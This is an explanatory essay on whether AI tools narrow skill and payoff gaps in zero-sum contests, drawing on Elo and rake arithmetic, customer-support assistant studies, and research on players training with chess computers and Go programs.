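# AI assistance and skill gaps in zero-sum competition

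## Skill gaps, rivals and zero-sum games

Artificial intelligence tools now help people answer customers, write reports, play chess, trade shares and place bets. Studies have repeatedly found that weaker performers gain most from these tools. For example, an assistant for customer-support agents raised the output of novices most. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) lists narrower performance gaps within firms among the findings that a theory of such tools should explain, but it also lists settings in which AI widened the gaps.

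Most of that evidence comes from jobs such as customer support, where a novice can improve without making a veteran colleague worse off. In chess, a player who improves wins more only if the rival improves by less, and in poker, every extra dollar a player wins comes from another player. So the finding about novices leaves open whether weaker competitors who use AI win more often, and whether they end up with more money. A tool can improve a weak player's game and still leave that player poorer.

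### What makes a contest zero-sum

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains, the other side or sides lose. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, uses the simplest scoring for two-player games, +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Bacharach's *Zero-Sum Games* (2018) uses a slightly wider formal definition, under which a two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero for every pair of strategies they could choose. The players then want exactly opposite things, and "there is nothing for them to cooperate about".

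In a zero-sum game with more than two players, one player's gain can come at the expense of any of the others. Suppose a poker table has one expert and two beginners, and one beginner starts to win more with help from a program. If the extra money comes from the expert, the gap between strong and weak players shrinks. If it comes from the other beginner, the beginners as a group are no better off.

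Financial markets are zero-sum only relative to a benchmark, because shareholders can all grow richer when companies prosper. Harris (2015) points out in *Trading and Electronic Markets* that investing is zero-sum when each investor's return is measured against the market index, the average return on all shares weighted by company size. If some investors beat this average, others must fall short of it, even if they make money.

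When people compete for money, somebody usually charges for running the game. Poker operators take a commission from the pot, called the rake. *Beyond Chance* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) analysed online poker games in which the site took 5% up to a cap. Bookmakers build a margin into their odds, which pay slightly less than the true chances would warrant. Racing pool operators remove a share, the takeout, before paying the winners, and traders pay transaction costs. These fees make the contest negative-sum, because the players as a group lose money.

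A flat fee that both players pay whatever happens doesn't change how they should play. As MathWorld's *Zero-Sum Game* explains, if the payoffs always add up to the same constant, subtracting that constant from one player's payoffs gives a true zero-sum game with the same incentives. A rake that grows with the pot does change how they should play, because some hands that were barely worth playing no longer are. A charge on every trade does the same to marginal trades, so in both cases part of the skill is knowing when to stay out.

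### Two gaps, and two ways to use a tool

The skill gap is the difference in performance between stronger and weaker people doing the same task. One can measure it unaided, when everyone works alone, or aided, when they have the AI tool, and the two results may differ greatly. The payoff gap is the difference in wins or money between stronger and weaker competitors.

Competitors can use a tool before or after a contest to learn (study assistance) or during the contest to choose what to do (live assistance). Study assistance, if it works, changes the unaided skill gap. Live assistance changes the aided gap and may leave the unaided one unchanged, in which case the old difference returns when competitors lose the tool. Competitive programming has both kinds of assistance. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that the International Collegiate Programming Contest bans AI at its supervised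 finals, while Codeforces, an open website for practice and contests, has no enforced restriction. A finalist may therefore have trained with AI for years but must compete without it.

Who gains more depends on what the tool supplies. It is a substitute if it supplies skill that the user lacks, so that weaker users gain more, and a complement if it is worth more the more skill the user already has. (Yao applies the same two words to practice alone. There a tool acts as a substitute when it does the learner's exercise and as a complement when it explains and checks while the learner does the work. The wider sense, about who gains more, is the one that matters for gaps.)

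A single tool can be both a substitute for skill and a complement to it, and the model by Agrawal and colleagues shows fairly clearly why. In the model, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round the worker spots a further possible improvement with probability γ, carries it out, and earns a net benefit M. The work ends the first time the worker spots nothing, so its expected value is M × γ/(1 − γ). A tool that makes improvements easier to carry out raises M. For somebody who spots the next improvement half the time, γ/(1 − γ) equals 1, and for somebody who spots it four times in five, it equals 4. Each unit the tool adds to M is therefore worth four times as much to the second person, which makes the tool a complement to skill at spotting improvements.

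AI substitutes for skill in their example of a doctor making a diagnosis. It adds a fixed amount to the product of the doctor's skill and effort, and accuracy rises with that total along a curve that gradually flattens. At equal effort, AI improves a poor diagnostician's accuracy more than an excellent one's, because the excellent one was already near the top of the curve. With both effects combined, inequality may fall at first, as the tool replaces skill in carrying out tasks, and rise later, as differences in judgment matter more. This prediction is useful for thinking about contests, but the worker and the doctor in these examples have no rival.

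Players in a contest can choose between equilibrium and exploitative play, a distinction with no real counterpart at a help desk. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is one that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, that means picking each sign at random a third of the time. This strategy also wins nothing on average, even against someone who always plays rock. Exploitative play departs from the equilibrium strategy to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes. Against the rock player, paper wins every round until the opponent notices and switches to scissors. A beginner who memorises an equilibrium strategy can stop losing without understanding much. Exploiting an opponent requires noticing their mistakes first, and here a tool may well favour people who already notice a lot.

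### One pair of players

Chess has a convenient measure for all this. An Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength. Gaessler and Piezunka, in *Training with AI*, put a novice at about 800 and the world champion close to 2900. A game counts 1 for a win, half for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the difference between two ratings gives the score that each player should average against the other:

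expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − own rating) / 400))

When a player rated 1800 faces one rated 1500, the rival's rating minus the player's own is −300, and dividing by 400 gives −0.75. Ten to the power of −0.75 is about 0.178, and 1 / (1 + 0.178) is about 0.85, so the stronger player is expected to score about 85% and the weaker one 15%. The table in the International Chess Federation's rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) has the same figures for a difference of 300.

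If an AI tool adds 100 points to each player's strength, they stand at 1900 and 1600. Both play better chess, but their expected scores are still 85% and 15%, because the formula depends only on the difference in strength. Harris makes the same point about electronic traders, who do not need to be fast; "they just need to be faster than their competitors".

Suppose instead that the tool substitutes for skill, so the weaker player gains 200 points and the stronger gains 50. The ratings become 1850 and 1700, which halves the difference to 150. The stronger player's expected score drops to about 70%, and the weaker player's doubles from about 15% to about 30%.

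The tool may instead complement skill. If the weaker player gains 50 points and the stronger gains 100, the difference grows from 300 to 350, and the stronger player now scores about 88%. (FIDE's table, which uses a slightly different curve, gives 89%. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to that curve.) The weaker player would beat last year's self more often than not, but now scores 12% against the stronger player, down from 15%.

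Ratings compare players only with others in their pool, so if everyone in the pool improved equally, nobody's rating would change. The point gains above are the gains in strength one would measure against outsiders who had not changed.

The effect of narrowing a skill gap also depends on how wide the gap was. Narrowing it from 300 to 150 rating points gave the weaker player 15 more points in every hundred games. For a player who starts 700 rating points behind, the same 150-point gain raises the expected score from under 2% to about 4%. A study that reports only the gain in skill would record the same success for both players, even though the second player's results would barely change.

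### Adding money

If each player now stakes 100 and the house keeps 10 of the 200, a rake of 5%, the winner collects 190 for a profit of 90 and the loser loses 100. Without draws, a player's expected score is their probability of winning, p, and their expected profit is 190 × p − 100.

With an 85% chance of winning, the stronger player expects to make about 61 per game and the weaker to lose about 71. The difference of 10 is the fee. When the tool lowers the stronger player's chance to 70%, that player expects to make about 34 and the weaker to lose about 44. The table lists the cases, with money figures rounded.

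| What the tool does | Ratings | Stronger player's expected score | Stronger player's profit per game | Weaker player's profit per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1800 v 1500 | 85% | +61 | −71 |
| Both gain 100 | 1900 v 1600 | 85% | +61 | −71 |
| Weaker gains 200, stronger 50 | 1850 v 1700 | 70% | +34 | −44 |
| Weaker gains 50, stronger 100 | 1900 v 1550 | 88% | +68 | −78 |

The third row is as favorable to the weaker player as most accounts of AI and novices would suggest, but the weaker player still loses money. The payoff gap narrows from about 133 to 77 per game, and the weaker player loses 27 less per game. If the tool costs more than 27 per game, the weaker player would have been better off without it.

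Even if the two players were equally strong, each would win half their games and lose an average of 5 per game to the house. To break even at these stakes, a player has to win about 52.6% of games, which takes a rating about 18 points above the rival's. The 1500 player would therefore have to gain about 318 points more than the 1800 player.

The weaker player can decline to play, which costs nothing and gives a better result than any row of the table. Harris similarly says that the decision to trade at all is the largest single determinant of uninformed traders' costs. This matters for AI tools because people who feel more competent may play more. Someone who goes from one game a week at −71 to two at −44 wins twice as large a share of games but loses more money each week, 88 instead of 71.

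### Performance, wins and money

Every contest between people with AI tools therefore raises three questions, and the answer to one can be good even when the answer to another is bad.

Testing whether weaker users perform better, and whether they improve more than stronger users, requires a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the opponent. For chess, Gaessler and Piezunka use a strong program to compare each move with the best one available, then average the shortfall in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value). The test also requires some protection against self-selection. People choose whether and how to use a tool, so users may differ from non-users before they start. For example, players who pay for a training program may be the ones who would have practised hardest anyway.

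Whether weaker users win more often depends partly on how much their rivals improve and whether those rivals adopt the same tool. Gaessler and Piezunka therefore record game results separately from move quality. Raw win rates can mislead on websites that pair people of similar rating, because a player who improves soon meets stronger opponents and drifts back towards winning half the time.

Another question is whether weaker users end up with more money over all the games they play, after the house fee and the price of the tool. Potter van Loon and colleagues report poker players' winnings both before and after the house fee, called the rake. A player who wins money from the others at the table can still lose money overall once the rake is deducted.

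## Customer-support assistants and the workers they help most

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by online chat for a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Chats lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

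The assistant ran on GPT-3, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word) made by OpenAI. The assistant's developer trained the model further on customer-service chats labeled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how fast, giving more weight to chats by top performers. Another round of training favored replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical document. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to internal documents, and the agent could send, edit or ignore each suggestion. The assistant made no suggestions on topics with too little training data.

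The company could not give every agent the tool at once, because agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, only two people ran these sessions, and the budget covered a limited number of agents. Managers also tended to send members of the same team to different sessions to keep the service running. Colleagues in the same office therefore got access in different months, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter.

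This staggered start let the researchers compare agents who had just gained access with agents who were still waiting. In simplified form, they estimated

issues solved per hour = agent's own level + month effect + experience effect + β × AI + chance

where AI is 1 once an agent has access and 0 before, so β is what the tool adds. The agent's own level matters because managers chose who went first, and they seem to have chosen well: agents who eventually got the tool were already solving 2.0 issues an hour without it, against 1.7 for those who never got it. The formula can't rule out that managers picked people who were about to improve anyway. But a small randomized pilot gave similar results, and so did most of the researchers' checks that relied on when a whole team started.

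### Who gained

The AI assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 0.30 on average, a 15% increase from a base of 1.97. Chats became about four minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by an index of speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction from before the tool arrived. With the assistant, the lowest fifth solved 0.5 more issues an hour, a gain of 36%, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 issues an hour, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that took agents without it eight to ten months.

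With the assistant, the best agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems and received slightly lower satisfaction scores. The researchers suspect that the suggestions distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

The 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which many people still quote, has slightly different figures. It covers 5,179 agents and reports an average gain of 14%, with gains of 34% for the lowest fifth and 46% for agents in their first month. The average effect is 0.30 issues an hour in both versions, but the working paper calculates the percentage from a higher base of 2.12. The analysis of common and rare problems appears only in the later version.

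### How the best agents' habits spread

Good agents have many habits that nobody has written down. For instance, they ask more questions before proposing a fix, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. A conventional program would need a rule for each habit, but a language model can learn them from examples. It learns which replies tend to come before a quick solution, and the extra weight on top performers' chats pushes it towards their way of working.

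When a novice doesn't know what to ask next during a chat, the assistant suggests roughly what an expert would have asked. The novice sends the suggestion, the customer responds, and the problem gets solved sooner. The same suggestion only repeats what an expert already does, so the assistant acts as a substitute for skill.

Several findings fit this account. The researchers scored how similar agents' messages were on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical in meaning). Similarity between strong and weak agents stayed at 0.55 without the tool but rose to 0.61 with it, and the weaker agents' writing changed more. The rise is larger than it looks, because even a strong agent's own messages from before and after the rollout scored only 0.67 against each other. The researchers treat this evidence as suggestive, since changes in what customers asked about could explain part of it. Agents who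 followed the suggestions most closely also gained most, close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least, although people who follow advice may differ in other ways.

Software failures offered a better test of whether agents had learned anything. The assistant sometimes went down for minutes or hours, and agents had to work without it. If they had only been copying its suggestions, their chats should have returned to their old length. During failures, agents who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before they had it. Agents who had used it for three months were faster, and the gain was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions closely. Failures were rare and the estimates are noisy, so the exact size of the gain is unreliable. Still, the pattern suggests that agents learned from the assistant while using it, at least if they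 used it attentively.

The assistant shortened chats most, by 14%, on moderately rare topics, those between the 75th and 90th percentiles of rarity. Chats about payroll, taxes and accounts, which made up half of the total, became only about 10% shorter, although the assistant had the most training examples for these common topics. Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, but an uncommon tax question may be new to the agent and still appear often enough in the training data for the assistant to help. On the rarest topics, where training data was sparse, the gain fell to 11%.

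This mechanism depends on problems that don't adapt as workers improve. Login problems don't get harder because support agents get better at solving them, whereas a poker opponent may well change strategy against a better player.

### A narrower gap with a worse top

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a larger and cleaner test. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,940 first-year customer-service agents. Alibaba gave about half of them, chosen at random, an assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which agents could again ignore.

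Customer ratings, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 for the top fifth. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed by about 1.1 points, and roughly a quarter of that came from the top agents getting worse. The top agents' customers also came back with the same problem slightly more often.

Top agents used the suggestions in 18% of chats, against 39% for the weakest agents, so heavy reliance doesn't explain the decline. Ni and colleagues also found no sign that top agents received poorer suggestions or more simultaneous chats. A plausible explanation is that they divided their attention differently. Top agents who used the tool seem to have spent more time in other customers' chats, and they replied more slowly in the later stages, when the assistant had no more suggestions. The estimate of time spent in other chats is imprecise,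 so this explanation is tentative.

When the skill gap at a help desk narrows partly because stronger workers get worse, customers get worse service from those workers. In a zero-sum contest, the weaker player would benefit from that decline as much as from an equal improvement of their own.

### Education gaps with and without the tool

Support agents at one company have passed the same hiring process, so they differ less than people in general do. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of people in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and gave them all the same office task. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss and a short report, then wrote a reply that diagnosed the business's problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's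 GPT-4.1.

Without AI, participants who had completed more than half of a degree outscored the less-educated group by 0.548 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, here among less-educated participants without AI.) The assistant raised the less-educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the more-educated group's by 0.834, which narrowed the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. The remaining gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

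The chat logs suggest why a difference might persist. Both groups asked for about the same amount of help, but the more-educated participants gave more specific instructions and more often worked the AI's text into their own. Less-educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the whole answer.

Everyone then answered a few questions about the same case without the assistant. Among those who had used AI, the more-educated group scored 0.200 standard deviations higher. This gap can't be compared with the earlier 0.139, because the second exercise was a different test with its own scale. The fair comparison is with participants who never had AI, whose gap on these questions was 0.300, but the difference between the two gaps is well within the range of chance. Less-educated participants had a modest lasting gain of 0.171 from using AI, and there was no sign that using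 it harmed later answers on average.

Among participants who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent more time on the main task scored about the same on it as those who rushed, but about 0.67 standard deviations higher on the later exercise. Time is a crude measure of effort, and Cruces and colleagues didn't assign it at random. Still, the result resembles what happened during the help desk's software failures, when only the agents who had engaged with the suggestions kept their gains.

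### Bonuses and rank

Whether the help-desk agents were competing with one another depends on how the company paid them, and the two versions of the study describe their pay differently. According to the working paper, agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses "based on their performance relative to other agents". In the later version, agents generally earned bonuses for hitting set targets, such as a number of chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. The later description is more specific and presumably corrects the earlier one. The researchers had no data on individual pay.

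If the company paid by rank, with a bonus for the best fifth of agents, the number of bonuses would be fixed and that part of the job would be zero-sum. With the assistant, an agent in the lowest fifth improves by 36%, from about 1.4 issues an hour to 1.9. That is still just short of the old average of 1.97, so this agent would not get a bonus. The top agents would also have helped train their rivals, since the assistant learned from their chats.

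Under a fixed target of, say, 1.8 issues an hour, the same agent would start earning a bonus and nobody would lose one. But managers told the researchers that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them, and a target that follows the average works much like a ranking. Agents may also compete for hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work, so if customers don't ask for more help, some agents will have to lose hours.

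*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different pay arrangement for Alibaba's customer-service workers. Base pay grew with the number of chats a worker resolved, and the platform multiplied it by a coefficient for service quality. The formula did not depend on colleagues' scores. The best workers may still have lost money when their ratings fell, though neither Alibaba study reports earnings.

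The Argentine experiment did pay by rank. Cruces and colleagues sorted participants into three equal tiers, which received nothing, 12,500 pesos or 25,000 pesos (about $18) in gift cards. They ranked each person only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI, so the average prize was the same in all four groups. AI closed three-quarters of the performance gap between the education groups, but it could not have changed the gap in average payoffs, which the design set at zero.

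### The same task for everybody

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger accepts findings like these but thinks people read too much into them. The experiments give everyone the same task, but most workers do different tasks. A first-year lawyer drafts memos while a partner looks after clients. An experiment in which both drafted memos might find that AI helped the weaker drafter more, but that would matter little to the first-year lawyer if AI took over the memos. A study that gives workers a tool also can't show whether a firm will decide it needs fewer workers.

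Employment data give the objection some weight. Lichtinger reports, from work with Hosseini, that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites payroll evidence that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on standardized, documented knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations where people learn by practice. The first comparison could mislead, since firms that adopt AI early may differ from others. But the payroll evidence is uncomfortable, because documented knowledge is also what an assistant can most easily pass on to a novice.

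Lichtinger himself gives the best reply, which is that expertise makes people productive but also keeps others out of well-paid jobs. If AI lowers the expertise a job requires, more people can apply for it, and the extra competition holds down wages at the top. The Argentine results give this some support, because less-educated participants with the assistant did much better than more-educated participants without it, so an employer would have had good reason to choose them. In Lichtinger and Hosseini's model, easier entry narrows wage gaps while productivity gains widen them, and which effect is larger varies across the economy.

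So the reply leaves open the possibility that AI reduces inequality, but it depends on who gets hired, which the help-desk study did not measure. The objection matters less for contests such as chess, where the rules give both players the same task.

### Tools that do the work themselves

The assistants above suggested text and left people to act on it. Newer systems, often called AI agents, carry out a series of steps on their own. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the main productivity studies, including the help-desk one, all examined older tools that complete text or hold a conversation.

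Alibaba has tested a system closer to the newer kind. In August 2024 it randomly chose 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise an AI that handled standard chats by itself, while they answered the rest. Wang and colleagues found that the standard chats became 17% shorter and their ratings fell by 0.41 points. Ratings rose by 0.09 on the chats that workers still handled themselves, apparently because the workers could give them more attention. The main results don't separate strong workers from weak ones, so they don't show whether the weakest still gained most.

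When the system's monitoring software called in a worker only after the customer was frustrated, ratings ended up 0.93 points below those of comparable chats that people had handled from the start. When workers stepped in on their own judgment, usually earlier, ratings were 0.52 points below. Part of the skill is now knowing when to take over, and there is no particular reason to expect novices to be good at that.

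*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment in sales that supports this. A chatbot took over the routine first stage of the work and filtered out uninterested customers, which left salespeople with the harder ones. Less-skilled salespeople became slower and reported more stress, while skilled ones kept or improved their speed. The experiment included only 40 salespeople, but the explanation is straightforward. Novices can keep up with experienced workers on easy cases, and automating those leaves the cases where experience matters more.

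Supervision also requires noticing when the tool is wrong. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked faster and better. The researchers also picked a business problem that the model handled badly. On that problem, 84% of consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 71% of those with it and 60% of those who had also received an introduction to writing good prompts. Current models would probably solve that problem, but they fail at others, and these consultants were highly trained people working in their own field.

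The evidence on skill is mixed in software development, where autonomous tools have spread fastest. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. They also cite a study of more than 160,000 developers that found gains concentrated among the experienced. *The Capability Transfer* reports a finding by Sarkar (2026) that may help reconcile these results. Experienced developers accept more of what an autonomous agent proposes, while less experienced developers accept more suggestions from tools that only complete a line of code. Higher acceptance does not necessarily mean larger gains, though. Experienced developers may accept more because they ask for clearer changes or can check the result quickly, and in either case their benefit from the tool would depend on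 skill they already had.

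## Training against chess computers and Go programs

Tournament rules forbid chess and Go players to consult a program during a game, so a program can affect their results only through what they learned from it beforehand. The help-desk researchers could see what agents did alone only when the software failed, whereas every tournament game shows how players perform without a program.

### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

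The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. By 1981 worldwide sales had reached about 1.4 million machines a year. Players in the Soviet Union had almost no way to get one, because Soviet factories made no competitive model and a Western embargo on electronics kept out foreign ones. Imports picked up only around 1989, as the Iron Curtain fell.

Gaessler and Piezunka treated this delay as a natural experiment. They followed about 20,000 tournament players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union over more than 500,000 games between 1970 and 2000. In simplified form, they estimated

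player's rating = player's own level + year effect + age effect + β × access + chance

where access is 1 for Western players from 1977 and for Soviet players from 1989, and 0 before. The year effect removes whatever raised or lowered everybody's rating at once, such as new opening theory. What remains in β is how much more the players with access improved than players of the same age without it.

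Access raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, which gives an expected score of about 51.6% against an opponent who had been equally rated. In the staked game described earlier, a player needed a lead of about 18 points to cover the 5% fee, so this player would still lose money on average.

The timing supports the view that chess computers caused the Western lead. Western and Soviet players followed the same trend before 1977, Western players then pulled ahead, and the gap closed after 1989. Richer Western chess clubs are an unlikely explanation, because the lead disappeared just as the Soviet economy was collapsing. The Soviet catch-up is weaker evidence than the original lead, though, because open borders also gave Soviet players easier access to Western tournaments and books.

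Gaessler and Piezunka also compared how much players improved with White and with Black. Early chess computers varied their play little when they had White, so people usually took White against them. If training with the computers caused the improvement, people should have improved more with White. They did, but the gain was under one centipawn per move, and the difference between the two colors could be due to chance.

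The 11-point gain is an average over all players in a region where shops sold the machines, including those who never used one. According to a 1987 market survey, about nine million West Germans played chess, of whom 1.5 million owned a chess computer and 5.7 million didn't want one. Tournament players were presumably keener, but those who trained with a machine probably still gained more than 11 points.

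Ratings may also understate the gain, because many of a Western player's rivals had access to chess computers too. In games between Western and Soviet players, access raised the chance of winning by about 6 percentage points, clearly more than a gain of 11 rating points would imply.

Players in the sample were rated at least about 1,800 Elo, because tournaments usually require a minimum rating. The "weaker" players in this study were therefore strong club players, not novices.

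### The machine must be stronger than the learner

Only players rated below the strongest chess computer on sale in a given year benefited. The models of the late 1970s played at amateur level at best, so they mainly helped weaker tournament players. By the 1990s some played at grandmaster level (about 2,500 and above), and much stronger players benefited too.

To check that the machines' strength was what mattered, Gaessler and Piezunka reran the analysis as if each year's best machine had been 250 or 500 points stronger than it was. This wrongly counted many players as having a superior opponent, and the estimated effect shrank, often until it was indistinguishable from zero.

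Their explanation is that people learn from replies they couldn't have predicted. A strong player can predict a weak machine's moves and so learns little from playing it. For a weaker player, the same machine takes the place of a strong sparring partner, who is usually hard to find. Consistent with this, players in countries with many chess events per player gained less from the machines, since they already had people to practice with.

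This rule gives a reason for the skill gap to narrow, but only for a while. If the best machine plays at 2,200, it can help a player rated 2,000 but not one rated 2,400, so the gap between them shrinks. Once the machine reaches 2,900, it can help both, and neither has an advantage under the rule. The gap should therefore narrow most while the machine's rating is between those of the two players.

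The measured narrowing of the skill gap in the 1980s was modest, and only relative to players without chess computers. Gaessler and Piezunka found that the standard deviation of ratings grew between 1980 and 1988 by about 7 points in Western Europe and 15 in the Soviet Union, where players lacked them. The unaided skill gap among Western players therefore widened, but about half as much as among Soviet players.

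### Go after AlphaGo

Go provided a test of the opposite situation, in which programs suddenly became stronger than every human player. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, although experts had expected Lee to win all five. In February 2017, an update to a free program called Leela let every professional play against a superhuman opponent at home.

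Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined the first thirty moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. They used Leela's successor to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best move available. Before Leela's release, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points per move. After it, the average loss fell by 0.76 points, or about 30%, and players more often chose the program's top-ranked move.

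Results for an older program, Crazy Stone, support the rule from chess. Its 2015 version was rated just under 2,000, while the best professionals were rated around 3,800 (Go ratings can't be compared with chess ratings). Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professional play after its release. Professionals could already practice against a program whenever they liked in 2015, but it was too weak for them to learn from.

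Players at every level improved after Leela was released. Those in the bottom two tenths of the ranking reduced the points they gave away per move by up to 49.3%, and those in the top tenth by up to 44.8%. Weaker players gave away more to begin with, so similar percentage reductions would narrow the gap. For example, if a strong player gave away 2 points per move and a weak one 3, these reductions would leave them at about 1.1 and 1.5, and the gap would fall from 1 point to about 0.4.

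In the 1980s the best chess players gained nothing from computers, whereas the best Go players gained almost as much from Go programs, in percentage terms, as the weakest professionals did. This is roughly what one would expect once a program is stronger than every player.

The same research team reached a different conclusion about skill in *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which examined standard corner sequences in about 70,000 games from 2003 to 2021. These are set exchanges of eight moves that players memorize for the opening. Professionals quickly replaced old sequences with ones the programs preferred, and the best players did so most. By 2021 the ten most popular sequences made up 66.8% of those used by players in the top tenth, compared with 52.6% in the bottom tenth. The researchers' explanation is that a program gives a winning probability but no reasons,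 so a player needs considerable skill to know how to continue after the memorized moves.

The two findings are compatible. Top players may have absorbed more of the new knowledge and yet improved less, because their old moves were already better. Copying a sequence also measures adoption rather than how well someone plays. Move quality is a better guide to how contests between strong and weak professionals would change, and weaker players gained more on that measure. However, Choi and colleagues tested how results changed by age and did not report whether lower-ranked players began to beat higher-ranked ones more often.

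### Younger players gain at older players' expense

Choi and colleagues split the professionals at the median age, which was 27 when Leela came out. Before the release, the younger and older players' opening moves were of similar quality and followed the same trend. Afterwards both groups improved, but the win probability they gave away fell by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points more among the younger players. The researchers had no record of who used the programs. They suggest that younger players were more willing to trust a program and better able to use it.

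The younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016 and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Under the Elo formula, these win rates correspond to rating leads of about 22 and 60 points. Because Go games almost never end in a draw, the younger players' extra wins were losses for the older players.

The older professionals played better openings than before and still won less often, because their rivals improved more.

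AI's contribution to this shift is less certain. Holding other factors constant, Choi and colleagues estimated that younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of that increase. They also grouped players by their age in February 2017 and kept the groups fixed. Between 2015 and 2019 the younger group gained experience while the older group aged, which alone could have shifted results in favour of the younger group.

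Two other comparisons make it more likely that the programs did matter. Choi and colleagues found that players from China and South Korea, where AlphaGo attracted great attention, improved more than players from Japan, where it attracted little. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) also describes an earlier study of Go players in South Korea, which found that those doing compulsory military service, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

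*AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity* (2022) similarly reports that in professional shogi, or Japanese chess, AI narrowed the performance gap among players of the same age, but winning rates still fell as players got older. The paper suggests that the spread of AI led players to retire earlier. AI can thus reduce differences due to talent while leaving those due to age unchanged, or even widening them.

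Choi and colleagues did not test whether older players lost prize money. Companies sponsor the big Go tournaments, so players don't win money from one another as they do in poker, but younger and older players still compete for the same prizes. The strongest players also don't always earn the most. In 2020, South Korea's Shin Jin-seo, then ranked first in the world, won about $921,000 in prizes, while Iyama Yuta of Japan, aged thirty, won about $1.18 million.

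### Four decades of elite chess

Go professionals went from having no useful program to having a superhuman one within about a year. Chess programs improved gradually over decades, so their effect on the best players is harder to isolate. Bilalić and colleagues looked for this effect in 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. For each year, they took the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under 20 years old and the top 20 over 65, along with their opponents, and compared every move with the choice of a modern chess program.

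All three groups improved. Among the top 20, average accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that grow over the same four decades will be correlated. Checking whether play improved suddenly when engines did is a stronger test, and the top 20 showed no such improvement.

The juniors were the exception. Their play jumped around 1999, and the top 20's lead over them narrowed in the following years. The rule about stronger machines may explain this. Engines would have overtaken the juniors first, because the best juniors were rated about 200 points below the best adults, and engines only drew level with the world's top players between 2002 and 2006. But personal computers and the internet spread at the same time, giving young players access to game collections and strong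 opponents anywhere in the world, and the study can't separate these causes.

The second big change in engines came in the late 2010s. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, used a neural network to learn chess by playing against itself, and free engines soon adopted neural networks too. Bilalić and Vaci have published two conflicting accounts of the effect on players. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), a conference abstract based on 2.8 million moves, reported that adult elite players benefited considerably from the neural engines. Their journal article, based on four times as many moves, found no significant effect on the best players, "at least not yet".

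The journal version deserves more weight than the abstract, which gives no figures. The article compares eleven statistical models and checks each by fitting it to games with one color and predicting games with the other. Its introduction mentions a marked improvement in the late 2010s, but its results do not support this claim. If anything, the top players and juniors played worse in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of the pandemic or shorter time limits.

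Neural networks transformed Go but barely affected elite chess. Bilalić and colleagues point out that chess engines were already far stronger than any human by the mid-2000s, and that neural network engines added fewer than 30 rating points. In Go, neural networks took programs from well below professional level to well above it. Learners evidently benefit a great deal from a program that is stronger than they are, but much less from further increases in its strength.

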